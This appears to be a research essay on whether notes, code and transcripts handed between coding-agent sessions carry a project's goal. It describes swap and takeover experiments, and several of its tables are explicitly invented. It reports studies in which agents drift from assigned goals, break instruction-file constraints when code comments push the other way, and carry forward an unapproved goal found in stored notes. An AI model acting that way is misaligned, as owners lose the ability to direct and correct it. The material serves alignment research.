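The user's request can still reach the fresh sessions through the records. A raw trace may begin with it, and structured notes describe the problem and recommend the next action. Each record therefore needs a second version with the request and any restatement of it removed. If sessions pursue the purpose only when the trace includes the request, they are following the user's words, and the history of the work adds little. The experimenter should leave the repository's own notes as the first session wrote them, because the experiment is testing the effect of their content.

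In this invented example, each cell has 40 sessions, and every session starts with either search or export. Each number is how many of the cell's sessions start with search.

| How the session begins | Archive copy | Accountants' copy | Swap effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | 32 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Files and a summary | 28 | 7 | 0.525 |
| Files only | 20 | 10 | 0.25 |

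The simplest measure is how often sessions match the interrupted session's continuations, but default choices inflate it here too. In the accountants' copy, sessions with only the files match the continuations 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of the time. Sessions that ignored the files and chose export three times in four by default would match them just as often.

Comparing the two copies removes this problem, as in any swap test. The share of the purpose's effect that the files carry is

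$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{files}}}{\Delta_{\text{continued}}} = \frac{0.25}{0.65} \approx 0.38.$$

With the summary added, the ratio is 0.525 / 0.65 ≈ 0.81. With forty sessions per cell, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.05 to 0.45, so the files' share could be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%, even if the continued sessions' effect were known exactly. The ratio is meaningless if the continued sessions make the same choices in both copies, because the purpose then had no effect to pass on.

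The order of tasks gives more information per session. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of $m$ tasks by counting the pairs that both put in the same order, $S$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{S - D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four tasks form six pairs, so two rankings that disagree about one pair score (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. The experimenter should choose tasks that don't depend on one another. Asking the agent for a ranking is quicker than watching it work, but the answer reflects the agent's stated goal rather than its behavior. The question may also influence what the agent does next, so it is safer to ask in a separate copy of the session.

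A single line in the notes that names the next task could produce a large swap effect. To test whether the files convey the broader purpose, the experimenter can add two new requests to every copy after the freeze, one more useful to an archive and the other more useful to accountants. No earlier session could have ranked these requests, so if fresh sessions with only the files still choose differently in the two copies, they have applied the purpose to a new decision. The continued sessions remain the right comparison for measuring what the files preserve, but their choices match the owner's goal only if the interrupted session had not already drifted from it.

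## When the inherited record favours a different goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal. If a session drifts before a handoff, the next session receives a prompt that still states the assigned goal and a record of work towards a different one. For example, an owner may ask every session to build a product for accountants, but earlier sessions may have spent a week turning it into a document archive. The next session can follow the request or continue with the archive.

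If a session carried on with the inherited work when its prompt named a different goal, that would be stronger evidence of steering than most of the results so far, because the record would have outweighed a direct instruction. When the prompt is only "Continue the project", a session that follows the files is also following the prompt. A session that keeps to its assigned goal doesn't show that steering is absent, since the files may still determine whatever the prompt leaves open.

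Zhu and colleagues found that existing code can override a model's default choices, but a model that tends to build archives might build one whatever it inherits. The test must therefore include both records that favour an archive and records that favour a different goal.

### A simulated investment fund

The standard version of this test comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a fund's portfolio, and its system prompt sets its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, representing three months of trading, the agent gets a budget and a list of stocks. It also gets news articles and emails that contain arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. In some runs, the agent must first pursue the other goal as a temporary means, then notice that it has reached a target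 and switch back.

Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal, and $\psi$ the share of its final portfolio in stocks that serve the rival goal. With $e$ for the test run and $b$ for a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal, the two drift scores are

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

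An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2 for actions. The second score applies only to runs with a temporary goal, where the agent should sell what it bought for that goal.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with 20 random variations of each run. Under pressure and with a plain statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores for actions between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The gap could come from the models' own preferences or from more persuasive messages on one side. A stricter prompt ("your one and only goal") reduced drift in every case. After pursuing a temporary goal, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

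To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so context length alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to repeat whatever their context shows them doing, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

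Arike and colleagues then ran the first takeover, in which each model continued a record written by the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never scored above zero for drift through actions in 240 runs with a temporary goal, but it scored above zero when it continued a record from the weaker GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record. Most individual differences were again not significant.

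### Newer models and a drifted predecessor

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made the takeover the main experiment. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step $t$, so that an agent could recover from earlier mistakes:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and $B_t$ is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of the budget in stocks that serve the rival goal.

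The assigned goal was profit, and the messages contained arguments for lower emissions. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at or near zero in every newer model but not in GPT-4o-mini. The newer models then continued, for ten more steps, a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted for 30, with profit still the goal in the system prompt. Each condition had ten runs.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, generally recognised the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only the two GPT-5 models kept to it consistently. The table shows this result alongside three other tests.

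| Model | Kept to the goal after the takeover | Same, after a 32-step temporary goal | Adopted a reversed goal | Put the system prompt above a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Consistently | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
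| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No | Often |

For the second column, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps and was then supposed to pursue profit for ten more. The successors mostly identified profit as the current goal. They put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. In a similar run on its own history, Qwen described two old holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them, citing "no explicit sell orders", even though its system prompt told it to reallocate everything.

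Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It also resembles the behaviour of coding agents that added little to an inherited project because they treated the existing work as settled. In both cases, the agent leaves its predecessor's work alone when its instructions require a change, which isn't clear evidence that it has the wrong goal.

We can't tell these apart from the score, which also depends on how much history the successor inherits. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter and prices stay flat. A successor that inherits 42 quarters of wrong purchases, then buys only the right stocks for ten quarters and sells nothing, scores 42/52 ≈ 0.81. After a 16-step temporary goal, the inherited history is 26 quarters long, and the same behaviour gives 26/36 ≈ 0.72. Menon and colleagues found higher scores after longer histories and suggest that context length may be a cause, but this arithmetic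 could account for part of the increase. It can't account for all of it, because an agent that sells every wrong stock scores zero after either history, and Gemini with thinking recovered fully after the shorter one but not the longer one.

A clearer prompt removed some of the drift. The usual system prompt included a sentence requiring the whole budget, including old investments, to serve the goal. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently with that sentence but often fell short after the takeover without it, so some apparent drift is a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Adding the sentence improved most other models slightly or not at all.

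All the successors in the first takeover continued the same GPT-4o-mini run. The ten runs varied the stocks and messages that came afterwards, so we can't tell whether another drifted record would have had the same effect. No arm gave successors a GPT-4o-mini record that had kept to its goal, so we also can't fully separate the effect of the drift from the effect of inheriting a weaker model's record.

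Drift was weaker in a second simulation, which had five runs per condition. The agent ordered a hospital's emergency queue and had to put insured patients first, while the messages argued for treating the sickest first. After a takeover under this pressure, only Qwen drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because the choices were simpler, the histories were shorter, or the models' values played a part. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, which removes the predecessor's mistakes within a few steps, while stocks stay in a portfolio until someone sells them. If that matters, results in a repository would probably be closer to those for the portfolio, because code stays until someone changes it.

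### Reversing the goal

The takeover mixes the effect of a different goal with that of a different author. The reversal test avoids this by having each model continue its own messages. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. They counted the model as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged above 0.8 over the next ten steps. In almost every run, the model followed one goal or the other completely.

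The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately, while Qwen and the standard Sonnet consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with thinking usually switched. In one run, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks.

Something similar happens in a repository when the owner rewrites CLAUDE.md between two sessions. A fresh session has an advantage over the models in this test because its context contains the new file without thousands of words of its own earlier reasoning in favour of the old goal, though the code that resulted from that reasoning is still in the repository for it to read.

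Except in the GPT-5 models, a model's tendency to favour the system prompt over the user predicted little about how well it resisted drift. Menon and colleagues tested this tendency by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt, adding a user message that demanded low emissions instead, and removing all other pressure. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in all ten runs and also did well elsewhere. Qwen followed it next most often but drifted easily after takeovers. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they switched reliably in the reversal test.

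Seven model versions are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a weak one is plausible because the instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and an agent's past actions are not instructions. A model can learn to ignore a user who contradicts the system prompt and still imitate a long series of examples. Training on conflicts between roles may therefore do little to keep an agent from imitating earlier work.

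### Code comments against AGENTS.md

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test inside a repository. The test used OpenCode, an open-source harness that loads AGENTS.md into the system prompt. The file contained a strict constraint that favoured one value over another. In half of the conditions, the code also contained comments in favour of the opposite value, some mildly worded and others forceful.

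The study covered three pairs of values: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. Each pair had four conditions, in which the constraint favoured one value or the other and the comments were present or absent. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did ten runs per condition, for 360 runs. Each run had 12 feature requests in random order. Every request forced a choice that a program could check, such as whether the new code anonymised user records.

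Each model broke the rules in AGENTS.md more readily in one direction than the other. When the file required full user records, adding comments favouring privacy took GPT-5 mini from no violations to almost complete violation, and Haiku also drifted strongly. When the file required privacy and the comments favoured useful data, these two models rarely broke the rule. Grok did the reverse, giving up privacy and sometimes saying so in its messages.

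In some conditions, violations also became more frequent during the run. When the constraint favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini complied at first but violated the constraint in every run by the ninth request. Haiku and Grok rarely violated it. Violations of a constraint that favoured convenience also rose over time for GPT-5 mini and Haiku. Even without comments, these violations rose for GPT-5 mini and Grok, but a second check, in which another model looked for deliberate violations, did not confirm those cases, so they may have been mistakes.

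In the experiments on outdated instruction files, agents usually followed the file, but the code that conflicted with it only set a precedent. Saebo's comments contained reasons and sometimes orders, and an agent could read a forceful comment as a sign that the owner's policy had changed. The comments also arrived with the code, presumably as tool output, so they overrode a constraint of the highest rank despite having the lowest rank themselves.

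The asymmetry suggests that the comments worked mainly where they agreed with values the models already had from training. They still had an effect, because GPT-5 mini complied with the data constraint until the comments appeared. But this is better evidence that a file can lead an agent to act on an existing preference than that it can give the agent a new one. Grok's privacy violations are the main exception. The study did not include an arm with no constraint, which would have shown what each model does by default.

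The choices also concern how to build features a user had requested. Because they involve values, they are closer to goals than a naming convention is, but no comment led an agent to pursue a different product.

The increase in violations over time is hard to interpret because all 12 requests shared one conversation. The agent might have reacted to the growing number of comments, to its own earlier violations, or to the growing distance from AGENTS.md. Starting a fresh session for each request would clear the conversation but leave the comments and earlier code in place. If violations still increased, the repository itself would be causing the increase.

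### Inheriting a transcript and inheriting files

In the takeover experiments, the successor has its predecessor's entire transcript in its context window. A fresh coding session has only what the harness loads and the files the agent opens. Several studies suggest that this difference is large.

A transcript passes on habits as well as facts. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model continue another's series of shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks. For a habit such as the length of search queries, let $v_X$ be the predecessor's usual value, $v_Y$ the successor's, and $v_{X \to Y}$ the successor's value after inheriting the record. The shift is

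$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y},$$

which is 0 if the successor keeps its own habit and 1 if it matches the predecessor. In the shopping tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model that inherited the raw history of a 4-billion-parameter one mentioned the budget almost as rarely as the small model did. Removing the predecessor's reasoning from the history, or replacing the history with summaries, reduced the share of habits that carried over in all three kinds of task. These are habits rather than goals, but they fit the finding that agents imitate what their context shows them doing.

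In *The Handoff Tax*, a stronger model took over coding work from a weaker one. It closed less than half of the quality gap when it received both the weaker model's edited files and its transcript. When it received only the files, it closed 64% of the gap for the Claude models and 84% for the GPT models. The files alone therefore held the stronger model back much less than the files and transcript together. These figures measure success, not which goal the stronger model pursued, and it always had the original task.

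*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a fresh session that inherits a goal it was not assigned. The researchers gave an earlier session a goal that its owner would not have approved. A later session had an ordinary task, and stored text was its only source for the earlier goal. It carried out that goal in 71% of runs when the harness loaded the stored text automatically, but in only 11% when the text could survive only in a file that the session had to find and open. When the first session did not have the unapproved goal, the later session never carried it out.

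The main obstacle in the second case was that the later session often did not find or open the file. In Anthropic's harness, every session reads the progress note as part of its routine, so a goal in that note might act more like automatically loaded text than like a forgotten file. Notes can also steer more strongly than transcripts, as when a request to hurry through one chore became a standing priority.

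Transcripts also create a validity problem. A takeover experiment usually presents the predecessor's messages as the successor's own, and some models can tell that they aren't. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences into its earlier replies. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. In other cases it returned to its usual answer without recognising the insertion. A successor that resists a drifted transcript may therefore be rejecting text it didn't write rather than holding on to its goal. Files such as progress notes avoid this problem because they are openly the work of an earlier session.

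### A takeover test for repositories

A repository version needs fresh sessions that are assigned one purpose and given a project that earlier sessions built for a different purpose. In the invented example, the prompt tells each fresh session that the project is meant to be either an archive or a product for accountants. The earlier sessions built the project for one of these two purposes, and some fresh sessions also get the transcript of that work. Each cell below shows how many of 40 fresh sessions choose an archive feature first.

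| Purpose in the prompt | Archive history, files only | Accountants' history, files only | Archive history, files and transcript | Accountants' history, files and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 36 | 30 | 37 | 22 |
| Accountants | 12 | 4 | 22 | 3 |

When the prompt names accountants, the swap effect of the history is (12 − 4)/40 = 0.20 with files only and (22 − 3)/40 = 0.475 with the transcript. The transcript adds 0.275, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.52. The effect of the prompt, found by comparing the rows, is 0.60 with files only and an archive history. An agent in this example would mostly obey its owner, but the history would shift some of its choices towards the inherited purpose.

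The histories should come from several independent predecessors for each purpose, since one drifted run may be unusual. If AGENTS.md still describes the product as an archive, the test compares an old instruction with a new one. Another arm, with all sentences that state the old purpose removed, would show whether the code, tests and feature list convey that purpose by themselves.

New work and inherited work need separate scores, as action and inaction do in the investment fund. If an accountants' session builds only accounting features but keeps the archive's search page, it hasn't necessarily drifted, because the owner may want the page. The prompt should therefore include instructions for handling features that no longer fit.

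The agent should also have more than two options, because real features often serve both purposes and a careful agent might point out the conflict and ask which purpose the owner wants. Menon's and Saebo's experiments forced a binary choice in small, artificial settings, and their models are now at least a year old. Newer models may resist a drifted record better, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Even among the tested models, those that held a goal under pressure did not always hold it after a takeover.

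## What the results say about objectives that last across sessions

A project can keep moving in one direction for weeks although none of its sessions remembers another. One explanation is that the files hold the project's objective. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A fresh session has no memory of earlier sessions.
2. What it tries to achieve must therefore come from the model's weights, the standing prompt or the files.
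3. If changing only the files changes what it tries to achieve, the files carry the lasting objective.

The first step follows from the definition of a fresh session. The other two are weaker than they look.

### Testing the argument

The second step leaves out some possible sources of a lasting objective. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that keeps an objective across continuations until the agent completes it, with the model's weights unchanged. Wiping the repository would leave that objective in place. A scheduled job on the machine could also preserve an objective. An experimenter has to remove these other sources, or keep them identical in every arm, before attributing the effect to the files.

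With that done, part of the argument holds. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, model an agent that rebuilds its context at every step from its files and its last few actions. A version for whole sessions drops the recent actions, because a fresh session has none. Let $W$ be the weights, $P$ the standing prompt, $F_k$ the files that session $k$ finds, and $B_k$ what the session does:

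$$B_k \sim \pi_W(P, F_k), \qquad F_{k+1} = T(F_k, B_k).$$

The weights and the prompt are the same in every session, so apart from chance, any difference between session 2 and session 9 must come through the files. But if every session works towards the same goal, that goal could come from the weights or the prompt.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, an agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to summarise 80 papers. It covered all 80 when it kept its state in files, but only 27.7 on average when a compressed conversation replaced the files. The agent got its goal from the user's instruction and used the files to track progress.

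The third step treats anything that affects the goal as where the goal is stored. Suppose a progress note reads "Next: finish milestone B", and a separate planning document defines milestone B as search. Changing either file changes what the session builds, but neither file alone states the goal. The prompt also matters, because a feature list that steers a session told to continue the project may have no effect on one told to review the code and change nothing.

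The model's weights can contribute in the same way. For instance, Saebo and colleagues' code comments seemed to influence the models mainly when they agreed with values the models already had. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent's choice of tasks also depended on how its prompt was worded.

When sources interact like this, it makes no sense to ask which one holds the goal. An experimenter can still measure how closely an agent's direction follows the files by giving both versions of a repository to several models. If the swap effect is 0.6 with one model and zero with another, the files alone don't carry the objective. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the agent as its durable state, with a replaceable model and harness, but this is a proposal about what to preserve when an agent moves, and the paper grants that the model and harness shape current behaviour.

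A more modest conclusion survives: a swap effect shows that the files help to determine the direction, given a particular model, prompt and harness.

### Obedience or an objective

Even this may be weak evidence about objectives. A cook makes whatever is on the order slip, so swapping slips changes the dish every time, but the slip doesn't contain the cook's objective. By the same reasoning, an agent that works through a feature list is obeying its prompt, and the list only specifies what it must do to obey. The near-perfect swap effects for test commands and coding conventions fit this description well.

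The usual reply is that the objective belongs to the whole system of model, harness and files, even if no single session holds it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes agents that pursue goals stored as readable text and function as though they had desires. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), a stored sentence counts as a desire or a plan because of the role the agent's architecture assigns to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents would have real desires under many philosophical accounts of desire.

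Anthropic's harness told every session to pick a feature that did not yet pass from a list, so the list helped determine what each session worked on. A README sentence about becoming the best archive on the market may have no effect on that choice.

Reading a goal is also closer to having one than the objection implies. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examined the internal states of models that were writing code and found an encoding of the upcoming operation. The encoding was present before the model began the operation and carried over between programming languages. The model sustained it by repeatedly rereading the task text, so it isn't a goal if a goal must be a single representation that lasts throughout. But some theories of human cognition treat goals as something people retrieve from memory when they need them. Under those theories, the encoding qualifies, and rereading a file at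 the start of each session is no reason to deny that a system has a goal.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) requires a system to maintain its declared objectives across sessions until it completes or explicitly revises them. It argues that language models instead take their objectives from the latest prompt each time. A system that reliably rereads and updates its files could meet the requirement, even though no single session could meet it alone.

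The whole-system reply sets too low a bar for having an objective, since a kitchen with a rack of order slips is a system too. Anyone who makes this reply needs to explain what pursuing a goal involves beyond producing a result.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal account in which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice moves left or right to find cheese, which is usually on the right. If the mouse learns that the cheese has been moved, it changes direction. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

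A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

Suppose the customer's server stops accepting CSV files. The progress note mentions this, but the feature list still specifies CSV export. A session that builds CSV export anyway is responding to the text of the entry, while one that switches formats is responding to the purpose of the export. If sessions also correct the list, the system of sessions and files adapts. If only the owner corrects it, the system resembles the thermostat and depends on a person outside it to adapt.

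Kenton and colleagues also separate ends from means by removing the consequences of a possible end and checking whether the agent still adjusts to changes in how that end comes about. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position was only a means.

In a coding project, sessions might treat setting the `passes` fields in the feature list to `true` as an end in itself. To test this, the experimenter tells sessions that the fields no longer affect the release, then varies whether a unit test or a browser test sets a field to `true`. If sessions still tailor their work to whichever test sets the field, they are treating the `true` value as an end. The experimenter must not ask for `true` values in the prompt, because sessions that were only following instructions would behave the same way.

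This account partly supports the whole-system reply. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using rewards predicted by a "critic". A detailed model treats these as two agents with different aims, and the actor doesn't respond directly to changes in how its actions affect the world. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent that does. Likewise, a session that only follows its list can be part of a series that pursues a product. But Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or an end depends on the variables in the model, so the coarser description is not the only correct one.

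MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options and an observation $s$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi'(D \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big].$$

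Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $\pi'$ ranges over models of an agent that achieves $U$ to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Suppose sessions given the accounting version of the files choose between an accounting feature and an archive feature, and pick the accounting feature 80% of the time. This gives a score of 0.19 for the goal of serving accountants. If sessions given the archive version also pick the accounting feature 80% of the time, the score is still 0.19, but the files contributed nothing to it. The measure compares behaviour with random choice, not with the model's default, so an experimenter has to compute it for both versions.

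Sessions that avoid accounting features 80% of the time score 0.19, the same as sessions that choose them 80% of the time, because the measure treats systematic avoidance as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed variant, which would give +0.19 for choosing the features and −0.19 for avoiding them.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect. For example, the choice between `print` and `logging` doesn't affect whom the product serves, so it is no evidence of a goal to serve particular users, even if a file strongly steers that choice. Most published experiments on repository artifacts measure choices like this one.

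*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, comparing two versions of a repository is still useful, provided the experimenter names the goal and the relevant decisions beforehand.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting external records as part of a mind is in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there before he looked, because his notebook does for him what memory does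 for Inga. They then add what is in effect a swap test, in which Twin Otto is identical inside but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get information from it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the past endorsement is necessary.

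An instruction file that the harness loads every time has the first two features and, judging by how agents behave, often the third. An old commit message lacks the first, since many sessions never see it. A feature list that an experimenter has swapped lacks the fourth, because no earlier session endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes an entry someone else slipped into his notebook. Experimenters can avoid that problem by having earlier sessions, working for different owners, write both versions of the files.

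*Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies these criteria to language agents and adds speed as a criterion. It argues that a store that responds in about 100 microseconds can become part of the agent's working memory, while one that takes 110 milliseconds over a network remains a tool. Clark and Chalmers seem to disagree, since they say a woman with a slow connection to her own memory still has her beliefs. A tenth of a second hardly matters for an objective that the agent reads once at the start of a session.

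The argument in "The Extended Mind" fits facts better than goals. Otto's notebook supplies the museum's address, but the wish to see the exhibition is his own. "The Extended Mind" mentions extended desires only in an aside about a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals. In a coding session, the prompt "Continue the project" takes the place of Otto's wish, and the progress note supplies the information needed to act on it. The obedience objection therefore applies here as well.

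*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, makes the standard objection to the notebook argument. They say that Clark and Chalmers infer that a thing is part of a mind from its close connection to one, yet neurons are connected to the muscles they control without being part of them. If they are right, even a swap effect of 1 shows only a tight connection. They also say that cognitive states must have meaning that doesn't depend on social convention, which rules out the words in a notebook or a feature list.

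In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds makes this mistake. But they require the system as a whole to take responsibility for what its representations mean. In a repository, one sign of this might be that sessions correct a list when it no longer fits the project.

Gertler argues in *The Narrow Mind* that the notebook affects Otto only through what he thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would go to 53rd Street. A file likewise affects a model only through its context window. Gertler also describes a demon that controls a woman's thoughts and meets all four criteria, though it would be odd to call the demon part of her mind. An owner who writes CLAUDE.md is in a similar position to the demon, since the criteria would count the owner's wishes as the agent's own.

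These philosophers disagree about what to call the notebook, but all of them could agree that editing it sends Otto to a different street. For someone who wants to redirect a coding project, it matters more whether the system works around an edit, reverses it or lets it fade.

### Blocking the usual route

A system that pursues a goal should find another way to reach it when the usual way fails. Suppose the feature list in the archive version asks for full-text search, and the experimenter makes the search library unavailable. An agent that only works through the list will report the problem and move to the next entry. An agent that is trying to help people find documents might add tags or browsing by date, although the list mentions neither.

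Finding another search library would prove little, because the entry names search as the goal and a competent but obedient agent would look for one. The alternative has to serve a purpose that no single entry states. The accountants' version, with the same block, serves as the comparison. If 24 of 40 sessions add another way to find documents in the archive version and 6 of 40 do so in the accountants' version, the files have raised the share of sessions that pursue that end by 45 percentage points. The block should be a fault rather than a prohibition, because a prohibition would also test willingness to break rules.

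### Altering the file that states the goal

In a restoration test, the experimenter deletes or changes part of the goal file and checks whether a later session puts it back. The agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study never repaired their stale instruction files, but the stale lines did not concern a project's purpose. No published coding study appears to have run a restoration test on a project's stated purpose.

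If a fresh session restores deleted archive entries, it must have found them or worked them out from the code, Git, another note, the prompt or the model's habits. The experimenter can remove these sources one at a time until fresh sessions stop restoring the entries.

Repairs can also be mere housekeeping, so the test needs two controls:

- Some copies lose entries that have nothing to do with the purpose. If sessions restore 18 of 40 archive entries and 17 of 40 neutral ones, they are tidying the list. If they restore 18 and 2, they are protecting the purpose.
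- In some copies, a message from the owner explains that the change was deliberate. A cooperative system should repair accidental damage but accept this change. If it restores the old purpose anyway, the obedience explanation fails.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes a question-and-answer version of this test, in which a model is asked whether it approves of an update that would replace its standing objective with another that also meets the team's requirements. This measures how the model answers a request for permission, while silently editing a file measures how the system acts when nobody asks.

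### Following one change through several sessions

The remaining test changes the files once, before the first session, and then leaves a whole chain of sessions alone. Half the chains start from one version and half from the other. Each chain counts as one observation, because its sessions depend on one another. Let $E(k)$ be the swap effect on the choice made in session $k$. In the simplest model, every handoff preserves the same share $r$ of the effect, the retention factor:

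$$E(k) = E(1)\, r^{\,k-1}.$$

For an invented case with $E(1) = 0.6$ and $r = 0.7$, the effect fades as follows.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap effect | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A simple chain produces this pattern. Suppose each session leaves a record that favours either the archive or the accountants, and this depends only on the record it inherited. Let $a$ be the chance that an archive record leads to another archive record, and $b$ the chance that an accountants' record leads to an archive record. If $q_k$ is the share of chains with an archive record after session $k$, then

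$$q_{k+1} = a\,q_k + b\,(1 - q_k) = b + (a - b)\,q_k.$$

The gap between the two groups of chains is multiplied by $a - b$ at each handoff, so $r = a - b$. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, $r$ is 0.7, and the share of archive records eventually settles at $b/(1-r) = 0.1/0.3$, or one third, whichever version the experimenter installed. The installed files steer the early sessions, but the project's eventual direction depends on $a$ and $b$, which reflect the model, the prompt and the harness. Research on iterated learning, which Liu cites, similarly predicts that when learners see only their predecessor's output, what they pass on drifts towards what they already expect.

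Liu's text games allow a rough estimate of $r$ for facts. With GPT-6 Astra, a correct statement stayed correct in the next note 87% of the time, and a missing one appeared 15% of the time. The difference gives $r \approx 0.72$, and the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol give 0.75. At these rates, about 30% of the advantage of having a fact in the first note would remain after four more handoffs. A project's purpose could fade faster or more slowly than the rules of a game.

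Measuring $r$ takes many sessions. With 200 chains per version, or 2,000 sessions in total, the 95% interval around an effect of 0.14 at the fifth session is about ±0.10. Even if $E(1)$ is known exactly, that puts $r$ anywhere between roughly 0.53 and 0.80.

Steady decay is also only one possibility. It would fail in several situations:

- The harness reloads an unchanged instruction file every time. The effect then need not fade at all, and $r = 1$ reflects the reloading.
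- The altered line concerns later work, such as "after the login page, build export". $E(1)$ may then be zero although the effect appears in session 3.
- Sessions finish the work in question. Once export exists, nobody chooses it again, so the effect vanishes although the purpose may not have. Giving each session a new pair of requests avoids this.
- Sessions keep rewriting the record. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) rejects the assumption that such updates are at worst neutral. *GUARD* (2026) reports that the performance of self-editing harnesses swung up and down and fell below that of the original agent, as new edits overwrote earlier skills. A project's direction could swing in the same way.
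- Code builds up. An archive list leads one session to write a document viewer, which gives the next session another reason to build archive features, so the effect grows.
- Projects differ. If $r$ is 1 in half of them and 0.4 in the other half, the average effect at session 5 is 0.31, not the 0.14 that the average $r$ of 0.7 would predict.

### What the patterns imply for redirecting a system

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Effect of editing or resetting the files |
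|---|---|---|
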